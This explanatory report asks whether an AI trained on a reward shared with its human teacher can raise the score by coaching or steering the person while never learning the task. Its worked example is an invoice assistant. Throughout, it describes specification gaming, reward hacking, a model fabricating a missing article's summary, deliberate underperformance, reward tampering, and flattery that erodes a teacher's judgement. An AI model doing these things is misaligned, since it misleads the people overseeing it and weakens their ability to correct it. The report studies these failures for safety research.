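# Can an AI that learns from human teaching end up teaching the human to do the task instead?

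## Learning from a human teacher: the setting and the terms

Many AI systems learn at least part of their work from people. An operator guides a robot arm through a movement until the arm can repeat it, or an employee shows an office program how the firm files its letters. The goal is usually for the system to take over the work so that the person can do something else. Whether that happens depends on the score used to train the system. If the score measures only how well the work is done, the system can also raise it by making the person better at the work, and it may then never learn to do the job itself.

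The *agent* is the AI system meant to learn the task. The *teacher* is the human who knows which result is right and instructs, demonstrates, corrects or rates.

### Ways of teaching

The simplest way to teach an agent is by demonstration, which means showing it how to do the task. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave driving as their example. People drive every day, but hardly anyone could write down exactly how a driver should trade one demand against another. So the teacher drives instead, and the agent records what the teacher does in each situation and learns from the record.

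A correction is a teacher's response to the agent's own attempt at a task. Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup over a laptop. The teacher pushes the arm to one side, and the learning program uses the push as evidence of what the teacher cares about. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds another kind of correction, in which the person rearranges the scene instead of moving the robot. Here, the teacher would move the laptop.

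Rating a task takes less skill than demonstrating it. Someone who can't ice a cake can still give one a seven out of ten. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as a number given to a stretch of behaviour (1 to 10 in its experiments) and a comparison as a choice between two stretches. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down what the teacher wants further than demonstrations or corrections can, because a teacher may compare any two courses of action, while a demonstration gives information only about the alternatives available from the same starting point. The proof covers all the comparisons a teacher could make, but a real teacher will make only a small fraction of them.

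MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that a real person's rating of a decision also depends partly on how the learner currently behaves. A trainer might praise a clumsy attempt in the first week and mark down the same attempt in the fourth.

An instruction tells the learner in words what the teacher wants. In *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues describe a care robot that lifts an elderly person out of a wheelchair while the person says "slower" or "careful". The robot must already be able to interpret those words. They suggest that language suits long tasks with many steps to put in order, while physical guidance may be better for teaching a single movement.

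In free interaction, nobody fixes the format beforehand. Both sides act, and the agent learns what it can from whatever the teacher does. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) gives the example of unloading a dishwasher. Once the agent has seen enough of the kitchen, the teacher may only have to point at the right drawer.

It is hard to say which form works best. Metz and colleagues trained agents on six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. General judgements about kinds of situation ("states like these are good") usually gave the best results, but demonstrations worked better for a simulated swimmer. The researchers simulated all the feedback. They calculated the ratings, comparisons and general judgements from each task's true reward, and took the demonstrations and corrections from programs that already performed the task well. The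 results therefore show how much each form of teaching can convey when the teacher, unlike a person, makes no mistakes.

### Policy and reward

Teaching in any form has to change the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to select actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the policy as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. After acting, the agent receives a number called a reward. Reinforcement learning uses experience to adjust the policy so that the total reward over time goes up. If a change to the policy brings more reward, training tends to keep it, no matter how the good result was achieved or who achieved it.

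A designer can write the reward by hand, much as the maker of a game decides what earns points. Alternatively, a program can estimate the reward from the teacher's feedback. For comparisons, Metz and colleagues use a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that the teacher prefers behaviour A to behaviour B at

exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))),

where r is the estimated reward and β expresses how reliably the teacher picks the better of the two. The program looks for the r that makes the teacher's actual choices most probable, and the agent then trains on that r.

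Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. The paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* poses the problem as finding the reward function that an optimally behaving actor was maximising. Small children do something similar. Thomaz and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which an adult switched on a light with her head. When a cover kept her from using her arms, the children who imitated her used their hands. When her arms were free, the children used their heads too. The movement was the same in both cases, but the children drew different conclusions about her goal.

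A robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning could infer that the person wants coffee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with learning this way. First, the robot could end up wanting coffee for itself, when its reward should instead go up when the person gets coffee. Second, somebody who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. A further difficulty is that many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

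### Goal knowledge and skill

When inverse reinforcement learning succeeds, the agent has *goal knowledge*, meaning it knows which outcome the human wants. It may still lack *skill*, the ability to bring about that outcome without help. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the method, treats these as separate tasks, because an agent that has the right reward must still find a policy that earns it.

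Young chimpanzees go through a stage of knowing the goal of a task without having the skill to do it. According to Thomaz and colleagues, a young chimp at first only eats the nuts that its mother has cracked. Later it starts to bring her nuts, which shows that it understands the goal. It then needs many years of trial and error before it can crack them itself, though bringing them to its mother is a fairly effective way to get them cracked in the meantime.

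Woodward and colleagues found the reverse case when they paired their agent with people. They had trained an assistant to gather fruit on a small grid with a partner who knew whether lemons or plums counted. The assistant had to infer which fruit counted from the partner's moves. Ten human participants then took the partner's place. In 12% of the games, the assistant misread the person and collected the wrong fruit throughout. In the rest, the human-assistant pairs scored as well as the pairs of trained programs. The assistant could already gather fruit, so to avoid the failures it needed to get better at reading people, not at gathering.

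### The pair's score and the agent's own ability

The human and the agent in these games receive a *shared reward*, a single score for both. Each object of the right kind adds a point and each object of the wrong kind takes one away, no matter who picked it up. In another experiment of the same series, Woodward and colleagues used a program in place of the human. This informed player scored 4.0 on average when playing alone. When it was paired with an assistant that had no memory, and so could not learn the target by watching, the pair scored 4.1.

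The informed player earned all 4.1 of the team's points, although the total alone makes the team seem to be doing reasonably well. The assistant moved about 80% of the time but never collected an object, so it earned 0 points. With an assistant that had memory, the pair scored 4.6 points, of which the assistant earned 1.3.

Even the 1.3 is a contribution made with the informed player still on the grid. Finding out what an agent can do by itself requires a *solo test*, a measurement of its performance with the teacher absent. In one set-up that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, the human and robot take turns during a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in a deployment phase, which provides such a test. Thomaz and colleagues count something as learning only when the learner improves its own performance through experience. If a pair's score rises because the teacher got better,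 the teacher has learned rather than the agent.

### Specification problems

A designer who wants a competent agent but rewards the score of the pair has a *specification problem*, a gap between what the designer wants and what the stated objective rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the source of the term, describes small test worlds on a grid, each with two scoring rules. The agent sees the reward but not the performance function, which expresses what the designer cares about. A world has a specification problem when the two rules differ.

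In one of these worlds, the agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, but a box stands in the way. The quick route pushes the box where the agent can't push it back, while a slightly longer route keeps the move reversible. The reward favours the quick route, but the performance function deducts points for leaving the box stuck. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging an agent by a rule it cannot see may seem unfair, but argue that real designers are in much the same position, since the full rule exists only in the behaviour they were hoping for.

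*Specification gaming* is behaviour that exploits such a gap. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an agent that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead. They also mention a student who copies another student's homework. This example is closer to the subject of this report because the copied homework is correct. The teacher wanted the student to be able to produce it, but the marks depend only on the answers.

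More capable models still game specifications. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if it scores highly but developers or users did not intend it. They tested frontier models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings, and every model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of them. In one setting, the model has a set of small office tasks. The file for one task is empty, and the check covers only whether there is an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of the missing article. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the specification 32% to 170% more often.

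Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reused the 2017 grid worlds to test language models. Some of the shortfall they found may have arisen because the models didn't know the objective, which the prompts did not state. When they told one model to complete laps of a race track, its hidden score rose from about −9 to about 22, but another model reached 48 without being told. Their training runs are better evidence of a real problem, because when they trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, that reward rose and the hidden score did not keep up.

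### The invoice assistant

A clerk in an accounts office sorts incoming invoices in batches. The firm buys an AI assistant and asks her to teach it to do this. She can teach it in any way she likes. She can sort a batch while the assistant records her choices, move an invoice it has put in the wrong pile, or grade its attempts. She can also tell it that freight bills go with the goods they belong to, or work alongside it and point.

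At the start the assistant cannot sort and does not know the sorting scheme. It can see which past batches drew complaints, but that record is more useful to the clerk, who knows the scheme and may spot the mistake in a returned batch at a glance.

The designer wants the assistant to take over the sorting so the clerk can do other work. The training objective counts correctly sorted batches, regardless of who sorted them.

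The assistant can raise the count by learning the task. It watches the clerk, tries placing invoices itself, and gradually gets them right as she corrects its mistakes. It can also raise the count by showing the clerk which of her own batches came back. She is conscientious, so she stops making those mistakes and complaints fall. The count then rises, and the office would probably be pleased, even though the assistant still cannot place a single invoice. The assistant doesn't have to deceive anyone or plan this, because training strengthens whatever behavior raised the count.

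Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied what is now called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. They note that sharing a reward gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, without a separate term for either. The clerk and her assistant also share a score. If improving the human would score just as well, what in the objective makes the agent learn?

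## What the failure is, and what only looks like it

If the clerk and the assistant sort more batches correctly, we can't tell from the count alone which of them has improved. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn that success at a task can hide misconceptions and dependence, and that anyone assessing what a person and an agent have learned together must measure changes in both.

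### Four conditions

The failure has happened when all of these are true:

1. The designer intended the agent to acquire a capability, whether a skill, goal knowledge or both.
2. The agent's score went up.
3. It went up because the teacher changed. She became more skilled, worked harder, asked for something else or judged the results differently.
4. When someone tests the agent alone, it still lacks the capability.

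Suppose the office handles 100 batches a week, and 80 are right when the assistant arrives. The assistant shows the clerk which of her batches came back, and three months later 92 are right. The assistant still cannot place an invoice, so all four conditions hold.

If the firm had bought the same program to train clerks, the program would have behaved identically and nothing would have gone wrong.

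If the count had stayed at 80, the assistant would merely have failed to learn, and someone would probably have noticed. A rising count hides the problem and causes training to reinforce it.

The count can also go up without any change in the clerk. Suppliers might start printing a category code on every invoice, which would make the sorting easier for anyone. The firm would be wrong to credit the assistant, but the assistant would not have raised its score by teaching the clerk.

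If the assistant can sort the batches by itself after three months, the firm has what it wanted and a better clerk as well.

Many cases will fall in between; the assistant might manage 30 batches alone, for example. To see how much of the gain is due to the clerk, the firm could pair her with an untrained copy of the assistant. If the count stays near 92, the improvement came from her. If it drops, that does not prove the trained assistant can sort, since she may be doing worse without its reminders.

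The fourth condition depends on a solo test. In *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, Scheutz asks whether a machine must perform a task to convince an instructor that it has learned it, or whether repeating the instructions in its own words is enough. Reciting the sorting scheme would show knowledge of the goal but not skill.

### How an agent can improve a person at a task it cannot do

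Being good at a task and making other people good at it are separate abilities. The program AlphaZero plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, but Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that it would be far more useful if people could learn directly from its inner workings. Conversely, an agent with no skill at a task can still make a person better at it in several ways.

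The AI may have information that the person lacks. A swimming coach who would lose to everyone in her squad can still tell a swimmer that his left arm enters the water late, because she can see it from the side of the pool and he can't. The invoice assistant's record of complaints helps the clerk in the same way.

An agent can also improve people by letting them teach it. In Betty's Brain, a school program, pupils teach a computer character by drawing a map of how concepts are connected. The character reasons from the map and shows each step, so a mistake in the map leads to a wrong answer on the screen. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* says that pupils learn from such systems by putting together explanations, finding the character's misconceptions and changing how they teach.

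Chase, Chin and colleagues (2009), in *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect*, tested this with eighth-grade pupils learning biology. One group believed they were teaching a character, while the other believed they were learning for themselves. The pupils who thought they were teaching spent more time on reading and other learning activities, and learned more. Lower achievers benefited most. Both groups used the same software, so a more competent character cannot explain the difference.

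In a second study, with fifth-graders, the pupils who taught were also more likely to acknowledge errors. Chase and colleagues suggest that having a character to teach may give pupils a sense of responsibility and protect their egos when something goes wrong.

*Chrysalis* (2025) cites earlier work that found a similar benefit when people teach a language model. But the benefit depends on how people teach. According to *Exploring the Impact of an LLM-Powered Teachable Agent on Learning Gains* (2025), people who teach without structured support often just recite what they already know. An experienced clerk would probably gain less than a pupil who is new to biology. Still, she may discover that she has no reason for putting one supplier's freight bills in a different pile if the assistant keeps asking her why she does it.

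An AI can also leave the work to the person. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe a "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their example, both players on a two-player football team learn from the number of goals the team scores. One player becomes the better scorer. The team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. If the better scorer were a person, she would now take every shot and get all the practice. This is an inference, because all the players in their experiments were programs.

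Finally, the agent can change what the person asks for. Suppose the clerk's scheme has twelve categories, and three of them cause most of the complaints. The assistant suggests merging those three. After the merge, fewer batches are wrong, although neither the clerk nor the assistant has become better at sorting. The assistant could suggest this without understanding the scheme, just by tracking which categories lowered its score.

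### Teaching or steering

Dafoe and colleagues describe teaching as changing one's own behaviour to help a student learn better. An agent may have no such purpose, so it is more practical to look at the effect on the person. Teaching leaves her better able to get what she already wanted. *Steering the teacher* means raising the score by changing her wishes, beliefs or judgement instead of doing the task better.

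By this standard, showing the clerk a full record of her returned batches is teaching, and so is asking her to explain her choices. Persuading her to merge categories because the old ones lose points is steering. It would just be good advice if nobody in the firm used the distinction between those categories and she would have dropped it anyway. Formal accounts of manipulation are attempts to define the difference between teaching and steering exactly.

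Leaving work undone is harder to classify. Mirsky and colleagues list letting the learner practice independently as one of the choices a good teacher makes, along with demonstrating, explaining and asking. But a good teacher bases those choices on some idea of what the learner needs. An agent that leaves invoices for the clerk because its own attempts lower the score has only shifted work to her, even if she improves as a result.

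Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. If the assistant shows the clerk only the complaints about freight bills, she may rewrite the freight rules and leave a worse problem unfixed.

### Similar failures

An agent may **simply fail to learn**, without affecting its teacher. The memoryless assistant in the experiment by Woodward and colleagues is an example, since the pair's score was not statistically different from what the informed player earned alone.

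Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents among language models. They studied pairs in which one agent planned how to solve a maths problem and the other was meant to reason through it, with a single reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often copied the planner or left its part blank. The researchers also blocked the model's access to one agent's message and recorded how much the next message changed. By this measure, the reasoning agent contributed much less than the planner. One agent had left the work to its partner, and the pair's score on a standard set of maths problems did not improve, going from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it.

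A score can also rise while the teacher stays the same. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) notes that learners rewarded by people often find cycles of behaviour that earn reward indefinitely without completing the task. For example, if the clerk praised the assistant each time it picked up an invoice, it could keep putting the same one down and picking it up again. This is specification gaming, but it doesn't work by changing the clerk.

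**Deliberate underperformance.** An agent that can sort invoices but holds back will also do badly in a solo test. Mirsky and colleagues say that researchers must distinguish failures of reliability from strategic deception, and one low test result cannot show which has occurred. The firm could change the test so that it penalizes the assistant for sorting badly. If the assistant suddenly sorts well, it already had the skill. If it still sorts badly, it may lack the skill or have some other reason to hold back.

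A skilled agent can look incompetent even when it is doing its best. Scheutz imagines a robot that learns to assemble a chest of drawers from a manual and then finds shortcuts, such as working on several parts at once. The person watching no longer recognises the steps and cannot tell whether the robot has understood. The teacher should judge the robot by the finished chest of drawers.

**Tampering with the reward signal** is a different failure. The assistant could raise its score by deleting complaints from the log, but the invoices would still be in the wrong piles and the clerk would not have changed. When an assistant raises its score by making the clerk more skilled, the invoices do end up in the right piles. The two failures overlap when the score is the clerk's own rating, because an assistant that makes her less critical has changed its teacher and also corrupted the measurement.

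Scheutz also describes a rescue robot that earns reward for reporting wounded people. It finds an unhurt man in the rubble and injures him so it can report him. The robot raises its reward by changing a human, but the man is someone it reports on, not its teacher, so this case also falls outside the definition.

**Flattery.** Mirsky and colleagues warn that an agent's flattery can reinforce agreement instead of useful correction. Flattery meets the definition only if it changes the teacher's judgement. Suppose the clerk has always given higher marks to work that comes with a polite note. An assistant that learns to add the note is exploiting a weakness she already had. But if months of compliments make her stop checking for mistakes she used to catch, they have changed her judgement, and the definition applies as long as the assistant still can't sort.

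**People losing their skill.** The opposite can also happen, where the agent can do the work but the person who taught it forgets how. Mirsky and colleagues cite a study in which people who chose to use chatbots more also became more dependent on them, although the study did not establish that the chatbot conditions it assigned caused the dependence. Joint scores can hide this problem too. To find it, the firm would have to take the assistant away for a week and see how the clerk manages.

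### Hard cases

A *person who wants to learn* may welcome what her employer regards as a failure. Suppose the clerk is new and hopes to master the job, but the firm bought the assistant so that she could do other work. If she improves and the assistant does not, the firm has wasted its money, even though the clerk is pleased. This still counts as a failure, because the definition depends on what the designer intended.

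Some designers want both sides to learn. In *Mutual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a person and a robot learn from each other, and each one's actions serve as the other's reward. The person's progress is intended, and the robot fails only if it does not learn its part. In Betty's Brain and AI coaching, the person's learning is the main purpose.

Sometimes the *person is the cheaper worker*. Suppose teaching the assistant takes 40 hours of the clerk's time and then saves her five hours a week, so she recovers the time after eight weeks of use. If the firm scores the assistant on costs over one month, the best result is for the clerk to keep sorting. That isn't a failure if the designer cared only about that month. If the designer wanted an assistant that could sort, the agent has failed, and the short scoring period is the specification problem. Sunehag and colleagues' football team raises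 the same issue, since giving every shot to the better scorer may win matches but won't develop the other player.

An agent that keeps asking may have good reason to. In one of Woodward and colleagues' experiments, two programs moved around a tiny L-shaped grid with one object on it. One program, the informed player, knew whether the object was worth collecting, while the other, the assistant, knew in only half of the tasks. The pair lost points whenever the informed player moved.

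In the other half, the assistant learned to ask by moving to where the informed player could see it. The informed player then stepped closer if the object was worth collecting and stayed back if it was not. Averaged over all the tasks, the assistant earned 0.5 points and the informed player lost 0.1. The informed player spent a little effort answering, and the assistant used the answers to do the work.

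Learning could not have made those questions unnecessary, because the right answer changed from one task to the next. A solo test that left the assistant to guess would therefore be unfair. The tester should supply the missing fact, perhaps in a written note, and see whether the assistant can then do the task. If the clerk's assistant asks about every invoice and still can't place one after she answers, ambiguity doesn't explain the failure.

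Asking too often is a fault even in an agent that can do the work. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that may reschedule a routine appointment on its own but should check before cancelling an important meeting. Constant requests for confirmation would make the assistant nearly useless, but they would not make the user any better at keeping a calendar.

Law or safety *reserves some tasks for a human*. Suppose a manager must personally approve every payment above a certain amount. The assistant's inability to approve these payments is not a failure, because the designer never wanted it to approve them. It should still learn to gather the documents and check the figures. If it leaves that work to the manager too, and she gets faster at it, that part of the work fits the definition of the failure.

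Reserving a decision for a human does not guarantee that she really makes it. Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated approval requests are a burden, and that passing a decision to someone is useless if she lacks the time, context or expertise to make it. An assistant that gets payments approved by wearing down the manager has steered her, even though she signed every one.

### Where intention decides

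A record of behaviour is not always enough to tell these cases apart. The same log could show a clerk improving while her assistant learns nothing, whether the firm wanted a trained clerk, the cheapest sorting this month or an assistant that could take over. The cases differ only in what the designer intended. We can learn more from the behaviour of the agent that keeps asking, because we can give it the answer and watch what it does.

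The agent's own intention is not part of the definition. It matters only when we want to know whether a poor performance was deliberate.

The designer should therefore write down what the agent is meant to learn before training begins. Otherwise, a firm pleased that complaints are falling may decide afterwards that it wanted a better clerk all along. Scheutz observes that when a machine fails to learn part of a task from a human instructor, it is hard to say whether the learning algorithm or the instructor is to blame. A written aim would show that the agent had failed to learn something it was supposed to, though not who was at fault.

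## Why a shared reward does not settle who learns

A shared reward does not by itself make the agent learn. Whether learning brings a higher reward than coaching the person depends mostly on how long the work lasts and whether the reward takes the person's effort into account.

### The cooperative game

Researchers often model a pair like the clerk and her assistant as a *cooperative partially observable Markov game*. Woodward and colleagues define it by eight items, ⟨S, {Aⁱ}, T, R, {Ωⁱ}, {Oⁱ}, γ, H⟩:

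- S is the set of states the world can be in, and Aⁱ is the set of actions open to player i.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions.
- R gives the reward for a state and everyone's actions. All players receive the same reward.
- Ωⁱ is the set of things player i might observe, and Oⁱ gives the probability of each observation in each state.
- γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.
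- H is the horizon, the number of steps the game lasts.

The players try to choose actions that maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H,

where r_t is the joint reward at step t.

In the accounts office, the state includes the piles of invoices and the record of complaints. It must also include the clerk's skill, because tomorrow's sorting depends on it. When the assistant shows her which batches came back, it moves the game into a state where she sorts better. Coaching is therefore a move in the game, just like placing an invoice.

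Skill is a property of a player's policy, and the shared reward R does not take policies as inputs. For example, a skilled clerk might sort all the invoices in one office while the assistant is idle, and a skilled assistant might sort them all in another while the clerk is idle. The same invoices reach the same piles at the same times. If R counts only correct piles, both offices earn the same total, so optimising R will not favour either one.

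A designer can break this tie with an effort penalty, which lowers the shared reward whenever one particular player acts. This is possible because R takes actions as inputs.

### The invoice example in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that the office has 20 batches to sort and earns 10 points for each one sorted correctly. It loses c points for the clerk's effort on each batch she works on. Working alone, she sorts half of them correctly, so the score is 100 − 20c.

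If the assistant learns, the clerk spends 5 batches teaching it, and those batches earn nothing. The assistant then sorts the other 15 by itself and gets 90% right. The score is 15 × 0.9 × 10 − 5c, or **135 − 5c**.

If the assistant coaches, the office loses 2 of the 20 batches while the clerk goes over her mistakes. She then sorts the other 18 and gets 90% right. Her work during the review also counts, so the score is 18 × 0.9 × 10 − 20c, or **162 − 20c**.

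Coaching wins when 162 − 20c is greater than 135 − 5c, which means when c is below 1.8.

| Effort cost per batch (c) | Clerk alone | Assistant learns | Assistant coaches | Total batches needed for learning to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 135 | 162 | no number is enough |
| 1 | 80 | 130 | 142 | more than 32 |
| 1.8 | 64 | 126 | 126 | more than 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 102 | more than 14 |

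The last column comes from repeating the calculation for N batches. Learning then scores 9(N − 5) − 5c and coaching scores 9(N − 2) − Nc, so learning wins only if

N > 5 + 27/c.

The 27 points come from learning's slower start. Learning uses up three more batches than coaching, and each would have earned 9 points on average. But it also saves the clerk's effort on every batch after the fifth. If the score doesn't count her effort, c is zero, and coaching stays 27 points ahead however long the office keeps going.

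Discounting makes this worse. Suppose the work never ends, but each batch counts γ times as much as the one before. Learning then scores higher only if c is greater than 9(1/γ³ − 1). This threshold is about 0.28 points for γ = 0.99 and about 1.5 points for γ = 0.95. With heavy discounting, coaching forever can therefore score higher than learning, even though the score counts some of the clerk's effort.

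This result depends heavily on the assumption that both sides end up at 90%. If the assistant could reach 95%, learning would come out ahead after 59 batches, even with no effort cost. If it could reach only 85%, learning would never come out ahead unless c was above 0.5. So the incentive to coach is strongest where a well-coached person can do the job about as well as the machine, and it weakens if the machine will end up much better.

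The assumption about lost batches matters less. The clerk might still sort half the batches correctly during the lessons, whether the clerk or the AI is learning. Counting those batches lowers the threshold for c from 1.8 to 0.8. If c is zero, coaching is still the better choice, however many batches there are.

Once the assistant has coached the clerk, switching to learning is harder to justify because she gets more done when she sorts. Teaching the assistant would take up 5 batches that she could now sort at 90%, so the firm would lose 45 points instead of 27. Learning is worthwhile only if more than 5 + 45/c batches remain. With c = 1, the firm would need more than 50 remaining batches, compared with 32 if it had taught the assistant from the start.

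### How training picks a worker

These sums compare finished strategies. A training program has to find a strategy by trial and error, and a shared reward gives it only the joint result as feedback.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) explains that agents acting separately cannot work out exactly how much of a joint reward they earned. They also have trouble telling a teammate's experiments from random changes in the environment. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that if every agent receives the team's reward, a badly behaving agent is also rewarded for the others' good work. If the clerk improves for reasons unrelated to the assistant, training may still reinforce whatever the assistant was doing at the time.

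Early attempts also reduce the shared reward, as they did for the weaker footballer who stopped shooting. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how this can discourage an agent from exploring once its partner has a useful policy. The clerk already gets half her batches right on the first day. An assistant that tries placing invoices at random will probably lower that number at once, and any benefit would come later.

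Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) observe in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* that agents can solve a task as a team even if some of them don't learn to cooperate.

Small details of the training method can then decide which partner does the work. In the lazy pairs of language models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the planner and the reasoner shared the same weights and differed only in their instructions. The reasoner therefore had all the planner's abilities when it started copying the planner or leaving its part blank.

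Zhang and colleagues trace some of this to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the conversation to keep long conversations from dominating the training. Suppose a two-turn conversation and a six-turn conversation reach the same correct answer. Each turn in the short one gets a weight of 1/2, and each turn in the long one gets 1/6. Training strengthens the short one more unless the long one's turns produce updates at least three times as large. Conversations in which the reasoner contributed nothing tended to be short, so the formula favoured them.

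When the researchers removed the division, the laziness decreased but did not disappear. So the formula was part of the cause, and the shared reward did not correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists the same kind of free-riding among the known failures of language-model teams.

Some evidence also favours shared rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective score, without estimating any agent's contribution, and lets the agents develop their own roles. It cites earlier work in which simulated hide-and-seek players with a team reward came to divide the labour. But it also says that few methods for language models use the shared reward unchanged for every agent. Most either train only the planner or try to estimate each agent's contribution.

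That is enough for a hide-and-seek team, but an efficient division of labour may leave the invoice assistant with nothing to learn.

Sometimes how the human and the agent divide the work depends heavily on a setting the designer chooses. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent works on tasks such as crafting a stone pickaxe and calls in a human after a fixed number of failures. When the researchers raised that number from one to three, the human's share of the work on the pickaxe fell from nearly 30% to 10%. On the easier task of making a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time with a limit of five.

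### The object-gathering experiments

Experiments by Woodward and colleagues show how much an effort penalty can change the split. Each game lasted ten steps on a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds. The informed player, called the principal, stood in for the human so that the researchers could train the pair on very many games before bringing in real people.

The two programs trained together, and each learned to predict the joint reward that would follow from each of its own possible moves. The assistant's network therefore had to account for points the principal would earn, without receiving the principal's actions as input. Neither network changed during a game, so the assistant had to keep whatever it inferred about the target in memory. The researchers repeated the training ten times and tested the resulting pairs on 100 tasks that were not used in training.

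They ran this experiment twice. In the second version, the pair lost 0.4 points each time the principal moved.

| Assistant | Pair's score, no penalty | Earned by assistant | Pair's score, with penalty | Earned by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the target | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Has memory | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Has no memory | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| None (principal alone) | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | – |

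The assistant with memory earned 28% of the pair's points without the penalty and 89% with it. The task and what the two players knew were the same in both versions.

The penalty also made the joint score a better guide to the assistant's ability. The pair whose assistant could learn outscored the pair with a useless assistant by only half a point without the penalty, and by 1.6 points with it.

The principal's figures in the penalised version almost certainly include the penalty, though Woodward and colleagues do not say so. The two players' shares add up to the joint reward, which includes the penalty. In their question-and-answer experiment, which had a penalty of 0.1, the principal's share was −0.1. The principal knows the target, so it is unlikely to have earned a negative score by picking up the wrong objects, and the loss probably came from moving.

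If so, the principal's 0.4 points in the penalised version are its score after the penalty for its moves. It would score 0.4 per game by gathering one object with one and a half moves, or two objects with four moves. The assistant's 89% is then its share of the net score, and it gathered a smaller share of the objects.

Without any penalty, the assistant also learned something, because ten steps were too few for the principal to collect everything. A second skilled player could increase the shared reward by picking up objects that would otherwise have stayed on the grid. The invoice example differs because one competent sorter handles every batch and a second adds nothing. A shared reward gives the agent a reason to learn when there is work left over for it, as there would be in an office with a growing backlog.

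Woodward and colleagues conclude from the penalised version that the assistant can learn the task and then complete it independently. The assistant did most of the work in those games, but they did not fully test whether it could work alone. The principal stayed on the grid throughout, and in some games the assistant learned the target from the fact that the principal had not moved.

### People in place of the principal

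For the trial with ten people, the researchers used a new version that had no movement penalty and showed the assistant the grid as an image. Each person played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without, in random order. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone.

The people earned 2.9 of the 4.2 points and the assistant earned 1.3. Without the 12% of games in which the assistant misread the person, the pairs averaged 4.7 points, of which the assistant earned 1.9.

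The failures came partly from habits that the programs had formed together. In one of the earlier experiments, both programs tended to start by moving in the same direction, and that direction varied between training runs. A person using such an assistant doesn't know the habit. The assistant had learned to interpret one particular partner's behavior, and some of what it learned did not carry over to people.

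The trial is good evidence that an assistant trained on a shared reward can learn from a person and save her some work, but it provides no evidence about coaching. The participants saw on the screen which fruit to collect, and they could already steer, so the assistant had little to teach them. The researchers also didn't compare how well people played alone before and after working with it.

### The helper study

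A companion paper, *Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), describes an even simpler game, which two programs played on a row of five cells. Over 100 steps, 20 objects appeared, alternating between the left and right ends. On average, half of them added a point and the rest subtracted one. Only one program, the "prime", was given the objects' values. Each time the prime moved, the pair lost 0.1 points.

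Training went through three phases. First, the prime learned to collect good objects. Then the two programs learned to communicate and collected objects together. Finally, the helper took over nearly all the collecting. The reward the prime earned rose and then fell.

If training had stopped in the first phase, the joint score would have been rising, but the informed player would have accounted for the whole gain and the helper would have learned almost nothing. More training fixed this in this case because, with the penalty, the pair scored higher by moving work to the helper. Without a penalty, the pair might have had little incentive to change once the informed player was collecting everything.

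By the end, the pair had a simple code. The prime collected the first object if it was good and stayed where it was if the object was bad. Either way, the helper inferred which objects were good and collected them from then on. Even with a good object right beside it, the prime would wait for the helper to cross the whole row.

A prime trained to play alone moved 29.48 times per game and scored 5.99. With a helper, the prime moved 3.98 times and the pair scored 9.29. Of the 3.30-point improvement, 2.55 points came from the prime moving less and only 0.75 from better collecting. Most of the helper's value was thus the effort it saved, which a score that ignored effort would not have included.

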